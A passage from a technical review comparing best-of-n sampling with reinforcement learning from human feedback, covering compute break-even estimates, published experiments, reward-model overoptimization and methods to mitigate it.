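Neither guarantee carries over to the other setting. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error doesn't limit the loss of expected reward when rewards are unbounded. They also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism has many times the win-rate regret of their own simpler method, which draws many samples and picks one at random from the top 1/M. Their method doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows, but the developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where this property isn't needed.

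When an answer is either right or wrong, expected reward and win rate are effectively the same measure, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-n close to optimal. The choice of measure matters when answers vary in quality. A chat product that competes on users' preferences is closer to the assumptions of Sriraman and Block, while a service giving medical advice, where a rare bad answer can do great harm, is closer to those of Huang and colleagues.

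The guarantees are too weak to tell a developer which n to use. With a pairwise error of 5%, the term $n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ is already 0.8 at n = 16, and including the logarithm left out above raises it to 2.4. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing. The bound must hold even if all the errors fall on the highest-scoring answers, and a real reward model's errors may be much less concentrated there. The bound is weaker still for comparisons with a different model, such as a competitor's, because it then grows in proportion to how much more likely some answers are under that model than under the reference model.

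Huang and colleagues point out that the exponentially tilted policy, which PPO with a KL penalty aims for, can also fail to reach the lower limit on regret, whatever the value of β. The suboptimality of best-of-n is therefore not an argument for PPO. Training towards this policy would move computation from each query to a single training run, but it would not remove the weakness they found in best-of-n.

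## Experiments that compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Papers on RLHF often include best-of-n as a baseline, as Lambert notes, but few report it in enough detail to compare the two methods. The best-known comparisons judged by humans date from 2020 to 2023 and use models far weaker than today's. One ended in a tie, one favoured best-of-n and one narrowly favoured PPO.

### Three comparisons with human judges

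In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They ran PPO with KL penalties of different strengths, and best-of-n on the smaller supervised model with n up to 2,048. When the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, labelers found the summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model. The paper mentions this result in an appendix without showing the data. The result is consistent with the later theory that best-of-n gets close to the highest proxy win rate possible at a given KL divergence.

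PPO on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or 240 times the 32 GPU-hours that Singhal and colleagues needed in 2023. Best-of-n needed unusually little compute on this task because the summaries were short. Even 2,048 of them come to less than 100,000 tokens, about as much text as 200 answers in the worked example.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. The model was first trained to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, and a reward model was then trained on about 16,000 comparisons. Human judges preferred best-of-64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter imitation model to single answers from the same model 68% of the time, and preferred answers from the policy trained with PPO to those single answers 58% of the time. Applying best-of-n to the PPO policy gave little benefit over applying it to the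 imitation model.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 68% for best-of-64 and 58% for the PPO policy correspond to quality differences of 0.75 and 0.32. Judges should therefore prefer best-of-64 to the PPO policy about 61% of the time, though this was calculated rather than measured. The proxy win rate for best-of-64, which is based on the reward model's scores, is 98.5%, much higher than the judges' 68%.

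Nakano and colleagues suggest four reasons why best-of-n did better. Best-of-n uses more compute per question. Each attempt can visit different websites, and the reward model can score the results after seeing what each attempt found. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the imitation model and best-of-n, so it may have been more reliable on their answers than on the PPO policy's. Finally, best-of-n doesn't need the careful tuning that PPO does.

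They also suggest that combining the methods added so little because both optimize the same imperfect reward model, and because reinforcement learning reduces the variety of answers that best-of-n can choose from. They proposed training the policy for the quality of its best answer out of several. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) takes up this idea by optimizing max@k, the expected reward of the best of k answers. One earlier method that it uses for comparison rewards only the highest-scoring of the policy's k answers.

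Nakano and colleagues looked for the best combination of model size and n for a fixed amount of compute per question. They chose n = 4 for the model with 760 million parameters, n = 16 for 13 billion and n = 64 for 175 billion. Generating 16 answers with the 13-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 times as much compute as generating one answer with the 175-billion-parameter model. The largest of these three combinations takes about 3,700 times as much compute as the smallest.

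PPO did better than best-of-n in the third comparison. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions and trained a reward model on 10,000 human comparisons of the fine-tuned model's answers. Crowdworkers then compared each system's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models instead of crowdworkers, for both training and evaluation.

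| System | Win rate, human feedback | Win rate, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% | 37% |
| Best-of-16 | 51% | – |
| Best-of-1,024 | 51% | 45% |
| PPO | 55% | 47% |

The human win rates for PPO and best-of-1,024 each have a standard error of almost two percentage points. The gap between them is 4.4 points, or about 1.8 standard errors of the difference if we treat the two measurements as independent, so chance could explain it. Both methods clearly improved on the starting model, but going from 16 samples to 1,024 did not raise the human win rate for best-of-n.

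### The break-even volume in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* also reports timings for a single machine with eight A100s. PPO performed best after 40 to 80 steps, which took less than 2 hours. Generating best-of-16 answers for 20,000 prompts took about 4 hours, or 0.72 seconds per prompt. The paper doesn't compare the two directly, but its timings imply that two hours of PPO uses as much machine time as best-of-16 on 10,000 prompts.

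The formula based on FLOPs gives a similar answer. At 512 rollouts per step, 40 to 80 steps produce about 20,000 to 41,000 rollouts. Here, each rollout adds 0.68 queries to the break-even volume instead of 0.43, because the update went over every rollout twice. That comes to between 14,000 and 28,000 queries. The formula assumes longer prompts and answers than in *AlpacaFarm*, so we shouldn't expect an exact match.

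The break-even estimate of 10,000 is too low because the trained policy also has to generate an answer to each query. After 40 steps, its answers averaged 683 characters, compared with 278 for the starting model. Best-of-16 therefore adds the equivalent of only about 13.5 of the starting model's answers per query, which raises the break-even volume to about 12,000.

The second correction is larger, because Dubois and colleagues trained for 390 steps, well past the best checkpoint. If 80 steps took the full 2 hours, the whole run took almost 10 hours, and best-of-16 would use that much compute time after about 49,000 queries. A developer could stop earlier, but only after testing enough checkpoints to see that quality had peaked.

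The two systems compared at this break-even point differ in quality. For 1,000 queries, best-of-16 would have taken 12 minutes of machine time and reached a 51% win rate, while PPO would have taken about 2 hours and reached 55%. For 100,000 queries, best-of-16 would have taken 20 hours. PPO would have taken about 5, including generation, and given answers that were at least as good.

GPU time was also a small part of the project's expenses. The best PPO checkpoint took at most 16 GPU-hours to train. At any price below $15 per GPU-hour, that is less than the $242 paid to people to evaluate one model. The comparisons for the reward model, which both methods need, cost another $3,000.

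### Comparisons that give both models many samples

Two studies from 2025 gave the trained model and the less-trained model equal numbers of samples, and tested how many the less-trained model needed to catch up. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B to write programs that draw a picture from a text description. The reward was zero if the program didn't produce a picture. Otherwise it came from SigLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text.

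Chen and colleagues then sampled n programs from checkpoints at different stages of training and recorded the highest SigLIP score. Later checkpoints scored higher, though the gap narrowed as n grew. They extended straight lines fitted to the differences and estimated that the checkpoint from step 30 would need between $10^6$ and $10^8$ samples to catch up with the later ones. They concluded that best-of-n can't realistically match what reinforcement learning achieved.

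For mathematics, they cite a figure of $10^2$ to $10^3$ from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct, and write that the models before reinforcement learning catch up when k is in "the tens or hundreds". On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points better before reinforcement learning than after it at k = 128. They found the same pattern in programming and in questions about images.

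We can't tell from either result how many samples the untrained model needs to match one answer from the trained model, because both studies drew n samples from the trained model too. To see how much this matters, suppose both models' scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the untrained model, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8 for the trained model.

Best-of-4 on the untrained model averages 1.03, which beats a single answer from the trained model. If the trained model also gets n samples, its best-of-n average is 1 + 0.8m, where m is the untrained model's best-of-n average. The two are equal only when m = 5, which takes about two million samples. The figure of $10^6$ to $10^8$ therefore doesn't apply to the break-even formula, which assumes that the trained model answers only once.

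In one comparison, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO. They compared each trained model's accuracy on one attempt with the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. On held-out problems similar to the training data, the base model scored 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points higher.

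Pass@n is only an upper limit on the accuracy of best-of-n with a learned reward model, so the advantage in pass@256 may not fully carry over to best-of-256 in use. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct, which amounts to selecting with a perfect checker. Users rarely have one, and a reward model may pick a wrong answer even when a correct one is among the samples. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study what a model is capable of, not its practical usefulness.

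Lucky guesses could also inflate pass@k, since only the final answer has to match. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The untrained model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer had correct reasoning. To use these solutions, someone would still have to pick them out from the model's other answers.

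Chen and colleagues' selector, by contrast, would work for real users, because SigLIP needs only the description and the picture. But SigLIP was also the training reward and the measure of quality, so the curves can't show whether best-of-n with very large n would select good pictures or just ones that SigLIP mistakenly scores highly. In one of their other tests of the trained policy, a judge model checked whether pictures had the requested colours, positions and numbers of objects, and the score rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100.

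Results for image generators are also mixed. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) cites a comparison by Wang and Ying on the image generator SD3.5-M, in which the advantage of reinforcement learning shrank or reversed at large n. It also cites another study of SD3.5-M, which concluded that one sample after reinforcement learning matches or beats best-of-n. That study selected the best-of-n images with the same score it used for evaluation. According to *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, the choice of judge can reverse such a comparison.

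### Reward models and noisy labels

In *AlpacaFarm*, changing the source of the preference labels reversed the ranking of the two methods. Dubois and colleagues trained separate reward models on labels from crowdworkers, from a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of their labels flipped at random, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. In each case, the same kind of annotator also judged the results, but without the added flips.

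With labels from crowdworkers or the noisy pool, running PPO for longer or increasing n eventually led to overoptimization. With GPT-4's labels, neither caused overoptimization, and best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO.

Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 was far more consistent than people. A single annotation disagreed with the majority of three others 10% of the time for GPT-4, 35% for crowdworkers and 43% for the noisy pool. When they trained reward models without the random flips, best-of-n kept improving with n, whether the labels came from GPT-4 alone or from all 13 annotators. Of the three flip rates they tested, 25% and 35% caused overoptimization, but 17.5% did not.

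This is probably because noisy labels caused more errors in the reward model, and a larger n makes best-of-n more likely to select a response whose score is wrongly high. A developer with a better reward model can therefore use a larger n before quality falls. The human results from 2023 may understate how well best-of-n works with current reward models, many of which are trained on labels from language models, which are more consistent.

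But consistent labels can still be wrong. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human judges only about as often as a single person did. When people evaluated the PPO policies, the one trained on GPT-4's labels had a win rate of 50%, compared with 55% for the one trained on human labels. The advantage of best-of-1,024 in the GPT-4 experiment was measured by GPT-4, and people might not have seen it.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can give worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. This can happen when the scores are too close together. If a good answer scores 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, best-of-n always picks the good one when both are available. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised objective raises the odds of the good answer over the bad one by only about 10%.

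Best-of-n and reinforcement learning may give similar results if the reward model suits both methods. *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports PPO runs with several reward models, and the policies behaved much as they did with best-of-n.

### Tuning, the starting model and answer length

Carefully tuning the starting model can make the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning much smaller. Nakano and colleagues adjusted how long the imitation model trained and how randomly it sampled. These changes alone closed much of the gap they had seen between the imitation model and the PPO policy. If they had tuned only the PPO policy, they would have credited reinforcement learning with improvements that tuning the imitation model could also produce.

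PPO has many more settings to tune than best-of-n. Dubois and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and the KL penalty, and the penalty they chose for human feedback was ten times the one for simulated feedback. They also had to start the critic from the reward model, because starting it from the supervised model worked much worse. For best-of-n, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 to get more varied answers. PPO's narrow win therefore came from a well-tuned run, and a developer's first attempt might not beat best-of-16.

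The results of the graphics study and *AlpacaFarm* probably differ in large part because the graphics study's starting model was much further from its goal. That model, Qwen-2.5-7B, could hardly draw at all. In *AlpacaFarm*, LLaMA 7B could already follow instructions after supervised fine-tuning, and the best system raised its win rate by only 11 percentage points.

As training went on, the policy's programs became longer and used more shapes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the policy built a motorcycle from four parts at step 30 and from eight accurately placed parts at step 900. To match this, an early checkpoint would need to get all the extra parts right in the same sample, which rarely happens by chance.

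In mathematics, the untrained models already solved many of the problems now and then, so extra samples helped them more. Yue and colleagues' results apply to the training runs of early 2025, and they did not determine whether much longer training would let the trained models overtake the untrained ones at large k.

Answer length makes the human results harder to interpret. In *AlpacaFarm*, crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and both methods made answers longer:

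| System | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 278 |
| Best-of-4 | 479 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 496 |

Best-of-n needed 128 samples to produce answers as long as PPO's after 40 steps. Part of PPO's four-point lead over best-of-16 may therefore come from a preference for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues did not correct the win rates for length, and they were unsure whether their methods had made answers more accurate.

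Stiennon and colleagues corrected for summary length and found that it accounted for about a third of the gap between their PPO policy and the supervised model of the same size. After the correction, judges still preferred the PPO summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

### Equal samples, equal reward or equal compute

The studies also differ in how many answers each system could generate per query, and in what selected the best one:

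| Study | Selector | Measure of quality | Answers per query, trained policy | Answers per query, comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Learned reward model | Human judges, at equal proxy reward | 1 | Up to 2,048 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Learned reward model | Human judges | 1 | 64 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Learned reward model | Human judges | 1 | 16 or 1,024 |
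| Chen and colleagues | SigLIP, also the training reward | SigLIP | n | n |
| Yue and colleagues | Perfect checker | Correct final answers | k | k |

None of these comparisons holds total compute equal, which would require adding the compute used for training to the compute used to answer a chosen number of queries. In *WebGPT*, best-of-64 beat PPO but used about 64 times as much compute to generate answers to each question. When both systems were limited to one answer, judges preferred PPO to the imitation model 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues therefore say that reinforcement learning has some benefit when compute per question is limited.

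*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) comes closer to an equal-budget test, but it compares two training methods, GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and does not include best-of-n at inference. On a synthetic counting task, both methods used the same prompts, the same checker and, on two of the three prompt sets, the same number of rollouts. GRPO's accuracy was 8.4 and 9.2 percentage points higher on those two sets, so in this task at least, reinforcement learning made better use of its rollouts than a method that only imitates the best ones.

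## Experiments on optimizing an imperfect reward model too far

In *AlpacaFarm*, quality fell when PPO ran too long or n grew too large, at least with noisy preference labels. Finding where quality starts to fall requires judgements at many values of n and many stages of training. Paying people for all of them would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a second reward model instead.

### A reward model in place of human judges

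Gao and colleagues treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and called this model the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

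For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

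The gold score varies erratically for a single question and follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many. The gold model also has flaws, since it scored "pothole" above "sponge", the usual answer to the riddle. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from the model it imitates. It does not measure the gap between the answers people pick in comparisons and what they really want.

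### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depends on $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, in a different way for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

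They chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well.

We can illustrate the shape of the curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, values that do not come from the experiments.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
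| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The curve rises steeply, stays almost flat over a wide range around its peak, and then falls. Best-of-60,000 is hardly better than best-of-4, though it requires 15,000 times as many samples. Best-of-16 already gets 90% of the highest possible gain. Going from 16 samples to the peak at 147 would add only 0.10 standard deviations, and would lower the break-even volume in the worked example from 43,000 queries to about 4,500. A developer who pays for every sample should therefore stop well before the peak.

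For PPO, with α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, again chosen only as an illustration, the gain is 0.69 at 4 nats, reaches 1.00 at about 19 nats and peaks at 1.11 at about 55 nats. As in the experiments, PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and its gold score eventually peaks higher.

The higher peak suggests that a training run stopped at the right point can get somewhat more out of the same reward model. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models with mostly default PPO settings, and they warn that other settings could produce different trends.

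### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 3 points above average on the proxy then have a true reward 1.5 points above average, on average, and those that score 4 points above have a true reward 2 points above. The true reward rises only half as much as the proxy score, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

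The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse as answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and optimization will eventually produce answers that are much too long.

### KL divergence is a poor yardstick between the methods

Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would make PPO look far less efficient than it is, because a policy can move far from the reference model without any effect on quality. For example, if the reference model opens one answer in 1,000 with the word "Certainly" and the trained policy opens every answer with it, that change alone adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. Best-of-n can't make such changes unless they affect the score, because it changes an answer's probability only according to the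 answer's rank by score.

The two methods also move away from the reference model at different rates. Best-of-n's KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In PPO without a KL penalty, each update starts from the previous update's policy, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The proxy score is a better basis for comparing PPO and best-of-n, since both methods optimize it. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score. At first PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later reached a higher gold score.

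In their runs, a KL penalty stopped the policy from moving further, as ending training early would have, but didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the settings.

### A cheap reward model limits both methods

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β for both methods, so quality peaked higher and after more optimization. In the illustration, doubling best-of-n's β to 0.5 would halve the maximum gain and move the peak from 147 samples to about 6. The earlier break-even figure of 58,000 queries, for a 1-billion-parameter reward model and critic, did not account for this loss of quality, which also affects PPO.

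The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, so it gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Random guessing gives a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.693. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686, and training on the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684. With 8,000 different comparisons, the loss was 0.655.

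At *AlpacaFarm*'s prices, 2,000 human comparisons would cost about $600, and a reward model trained on them would be almost useless. Real projects may need more comparisons than the threshold, because people choose less consistently than the gold model does.

### The same pattern in grade-school mathematics

Later work has found overoptimization with newer models and with a true reward that doesn't come from another model. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, generated 512 answers to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. They selected answers with one of two small reward models, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) or Skywork (1.7 billion), and checked whether the final answer was correct. The table shows how many percentage points best-of-256 added to the accuracy of a single sample:

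| Policy | Selected by OASST | Selected by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST, the average score of the selected answers kept rising with n for all three policies. For Gemma and Llama, accuracy peaked before n = 256 and then fell, while for Qwen it was highest with a single sample.

The best n in this experiment depended on the policy as well as the reward model, so a developer who replaces the policy should test n again. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, two policies from the same family peaked at almost the same point. The two reward models here took about the same compute to run, so a small reward model need not be a bad one.

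### Estimating the best n

The proxy score always rises with n, so it can't be used to find the best n. The direct method is to have people judge the selected answers at several values of n. Schweisthal and colleagues developed an alternative for developers who already have a log of prompts, each with one answer from the unchanged policy and one judgement of that answer, such as a user's rating.

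For each prompt, the policy generates a pool of extra answers, which the reward model scores but nobody has to judge. The share of the pool that scores below the logged answer estimates that answer's percentile F. The developer weights the judgement of the logged answer by $nF^{n-1}$, the factor by which best-of-n changes the answer's probability, so judgements of high-scoring answers count most. The average of the weighted judgements estimates the true reward of best-of-n, and the developer can reuse the same data for every n.

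This estimate is right on average but noisy. For n = 256, the 3,973 judgements in the experiment were worth only about 25 equally weighted ones. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise with a second model that predicts the true reward of any answer:

$$\hat V_n = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big[\hat v_{n,i} + w_{n,i}\,(g_i - \hat g_i)\Big]$$

P is the number of prompts. The first term, $\hat v$, is the predicted reward of the answer best-of-n would select, averaged over all groups of n answers from the pool. The second term corrects this prediction using the weight w, the judgement g of the logged answer, and that answer's predicted reward $\hat g$.

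Suppose n = 16 and the predicted reward of the selected answer is 0.8. The logged answer is at the 90th percentile, which gives it a weight of 3.29, and its predicted reward is 0.7. The prompt contributes 0.8 + 3.29 × (0 − 0.7) ≈ −1.5 if the logged answer is wrong and 0.8 + 3.29 × (1 − 0.7) ≈ 1.8 if it is right. Neither value is meaningful by itself, but averaged over many prompts, the corrections cancel the predictor's bias.

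The simplest rule is to choose the n with the highest estimate. A more cautious rule is to calculate a lower confidence limit for the improvement over a single sample, choose the n with the highest limit, and keep n = 1 if no limit is above zero. For Qwen with OASST, where any n above 1 does harm, the simple rule lowered accuracy in 73% of repeated trials and the cautious rule in 14%. When the reward model is good, the cautious rule gains less than the simple rule, with an average of 20.6 points instead of 22.9 for Gemma with Skywork.

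Testing large values of n takes a lot of compute because the pool must contain at least n − 1 extra answers per prompt. In the worked example, generating and scoring 512 answers to each of 3,973 prompts would take about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, three times as much as the PPO run. Testing only up to n = 16 would take about a tenth as much compute as the PPO run.

### Softened selection

A developer can make the selection less aggressive instead of limiting n. Soft best-of-n picks one of the samples at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, so the top answer is the most likely choice but not a certain one. This approximates exponential tilting. The pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues is even less aggressive, because its weights rise only linearly with the score.

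Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between these two methods separately for each prompt. Their weight for an answer with score r, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$w = \Big[1 + (q-1)\,\frac{r}{\lambda}\Big]^{1/(q-1)}$$

As q approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-n, and at q = 2 it is linear. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under exponential weights, but only 1.7 times as likely under linear weights.

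The method sets q according to how closely the best scores approach the maximum of 1. It takes the K highest scores, where K is about √n, and compares their distances from 1 with that of the next score down:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}, \qquad q = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

The constant $\kappa_0$ is a typical value of $\hat\kappa$, such as 0.1. If the five highest of 16 scores are 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90, then $\hat\kappa$ is 0.38 and $q$ is 1.79, which is close to the pessimistic method. If the five highest are instead 0.52, 0.51, 0.505, 0.502 and 0.50, then $\hat\kappa$ is 0.02 and $q$ is 1.16, which is close to soft best-of-n.

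The reasoning is that strongly favoring the highest scores mostly exploits the reward model's errors when many answers score near the maximum, while cautious selection would waste most of the samples when high scores are rare. But $\hat\kappa$ depends only on the proxy scores, so the method can't detect whether a rare high score is a reward model error.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and *AlpacaFarm* instructions. As the number of samples grew, ordinary and soft best-of-n often lost true reward, while the pessimistic method stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the pessimistic method and avoided the decline seen in ordinary and soft best-of-n.

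The extra calculation adds almost no computation, because it uses scores that best-of-n needs anyway. However, Hsu and colleagues say that $\hat\kappa$ can be unreliable below about 50 samples. The method therefore works best at values of n where PPO becomes cheaper than best-of-n after relatively few queries. In the worked example, PPO breaks even at only 10,000 queries when n = 64.

### Several reward models instead of one

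Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models agree on most ordinary answers, but each makes some mistakes that the others don't. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

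Suppose four of five reward models give an answer 1 point and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2.0 to 1.5. The second wins if answers are ranked by their lowest score, 1.5 to 1, or by the mean minus half the variance, 1.5 to 0.

The experiment used Gao and colleagues' design with open models, and in some runs 25% of the labels were wrong. Best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples did not overoptimize when it used the ensemble's lowest score or a variance penalty, but it did when it used the mean score and the labels were noisy. In the noisy runs, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model. We should expect a smaller benefit at n = 16, because this comparison uses the largest n, where much of the harm from overoptimizing a single model has already occurred.

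For PPO, the two cautious scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy clearly worse. Four or five reward models were enough.

Ensembles increase the computation for best-of-n by a much larger proportion than for PPO. In the worked example, four more reward models of 7 billion parameters would raise the computation for the PPO run by 40%, but nearly quadruple the added computation for each best-of-16 query. The break-even volume would fall from 43,000 queries to 16,000. The policy and five reward models would also need 84 GB of memory, too much for one 80 GB GPU.

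Using smaller reward models avoids most of this extra computation. Five models with 1 billion parameters each take less computation in total than one with 7 billion. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped at every reward model size they tested, but that larger reward models were better, so using smaller ones may reduce quality.

### Correcting the reward model during PPO

As PPO changes the policy, its answers become less like those in the reward model's training data. The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same training distance into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. In the PPO illustration, two rounds would raise the gain at 19 nats from 1.00 to about 1.45, but the developer would have to pay for a new set of comparisons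 in the second round.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model without new labels. They weight each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to generate the two answers than the original policy was. If both answers are now twice as likely, the pair's weight is 4. The new reward model should be more accurate for the answers the policy generates now. The method also uses the current policy as the new reference model for the KL penalty.

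On Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a larger reward model as judge, this raised the win rate against the dataset's own summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with no more rollouts than ordinary PPO. A separate run tested the parts of the method:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the critic reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new reference model | 67.5% |
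| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

About two thirds of the gain came from changing the reference model, which requires no retraining. The weights had little effect because Ackermann and colleagues had to raise each ratio to the power 0.001 to avoid extreme values. A pair that had become $10^{21}$ times as likely would therefore get only about 5% more weight. The results come from one random seed, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

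Retraining takes more computation when there are more comparisons. If all models are the same size, one pass over 10,000 comparisons, including calculating the weights, takes about 8% as much computation as 100,000 PPO rollouts. Ackermann and colleagues could use about 278,000 comparisons because a model labeled them. One pass over them takes more than twice as much computation as the 100,000 rollouts between retrainings.

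### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no rollouts. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. These methods still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) showed this for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC.

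"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports experiments in which models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarize Reddit posts using DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the least affected of the three methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted the win rates well, but their formula for best-of-n fitted about equally well.

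With a weak KL constraint, many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data and then got worse. The usual training statistics did not reliably predict this, since neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones was strongly related to the win rate. A developer who uses these methods avoids the computation for rollouts and a reward model, but still needs independent judgements of several checkpoints to know when to stop.

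## Making best-of-n cheaper at inference

The break-even calculations so far have assumed plain best-of-n. A developer can reduce its cost, and so raise the break-even volume, by drawing fewer answers, abandoning weak answers early, or using less compute for scoring.

### Dropping answers partway through

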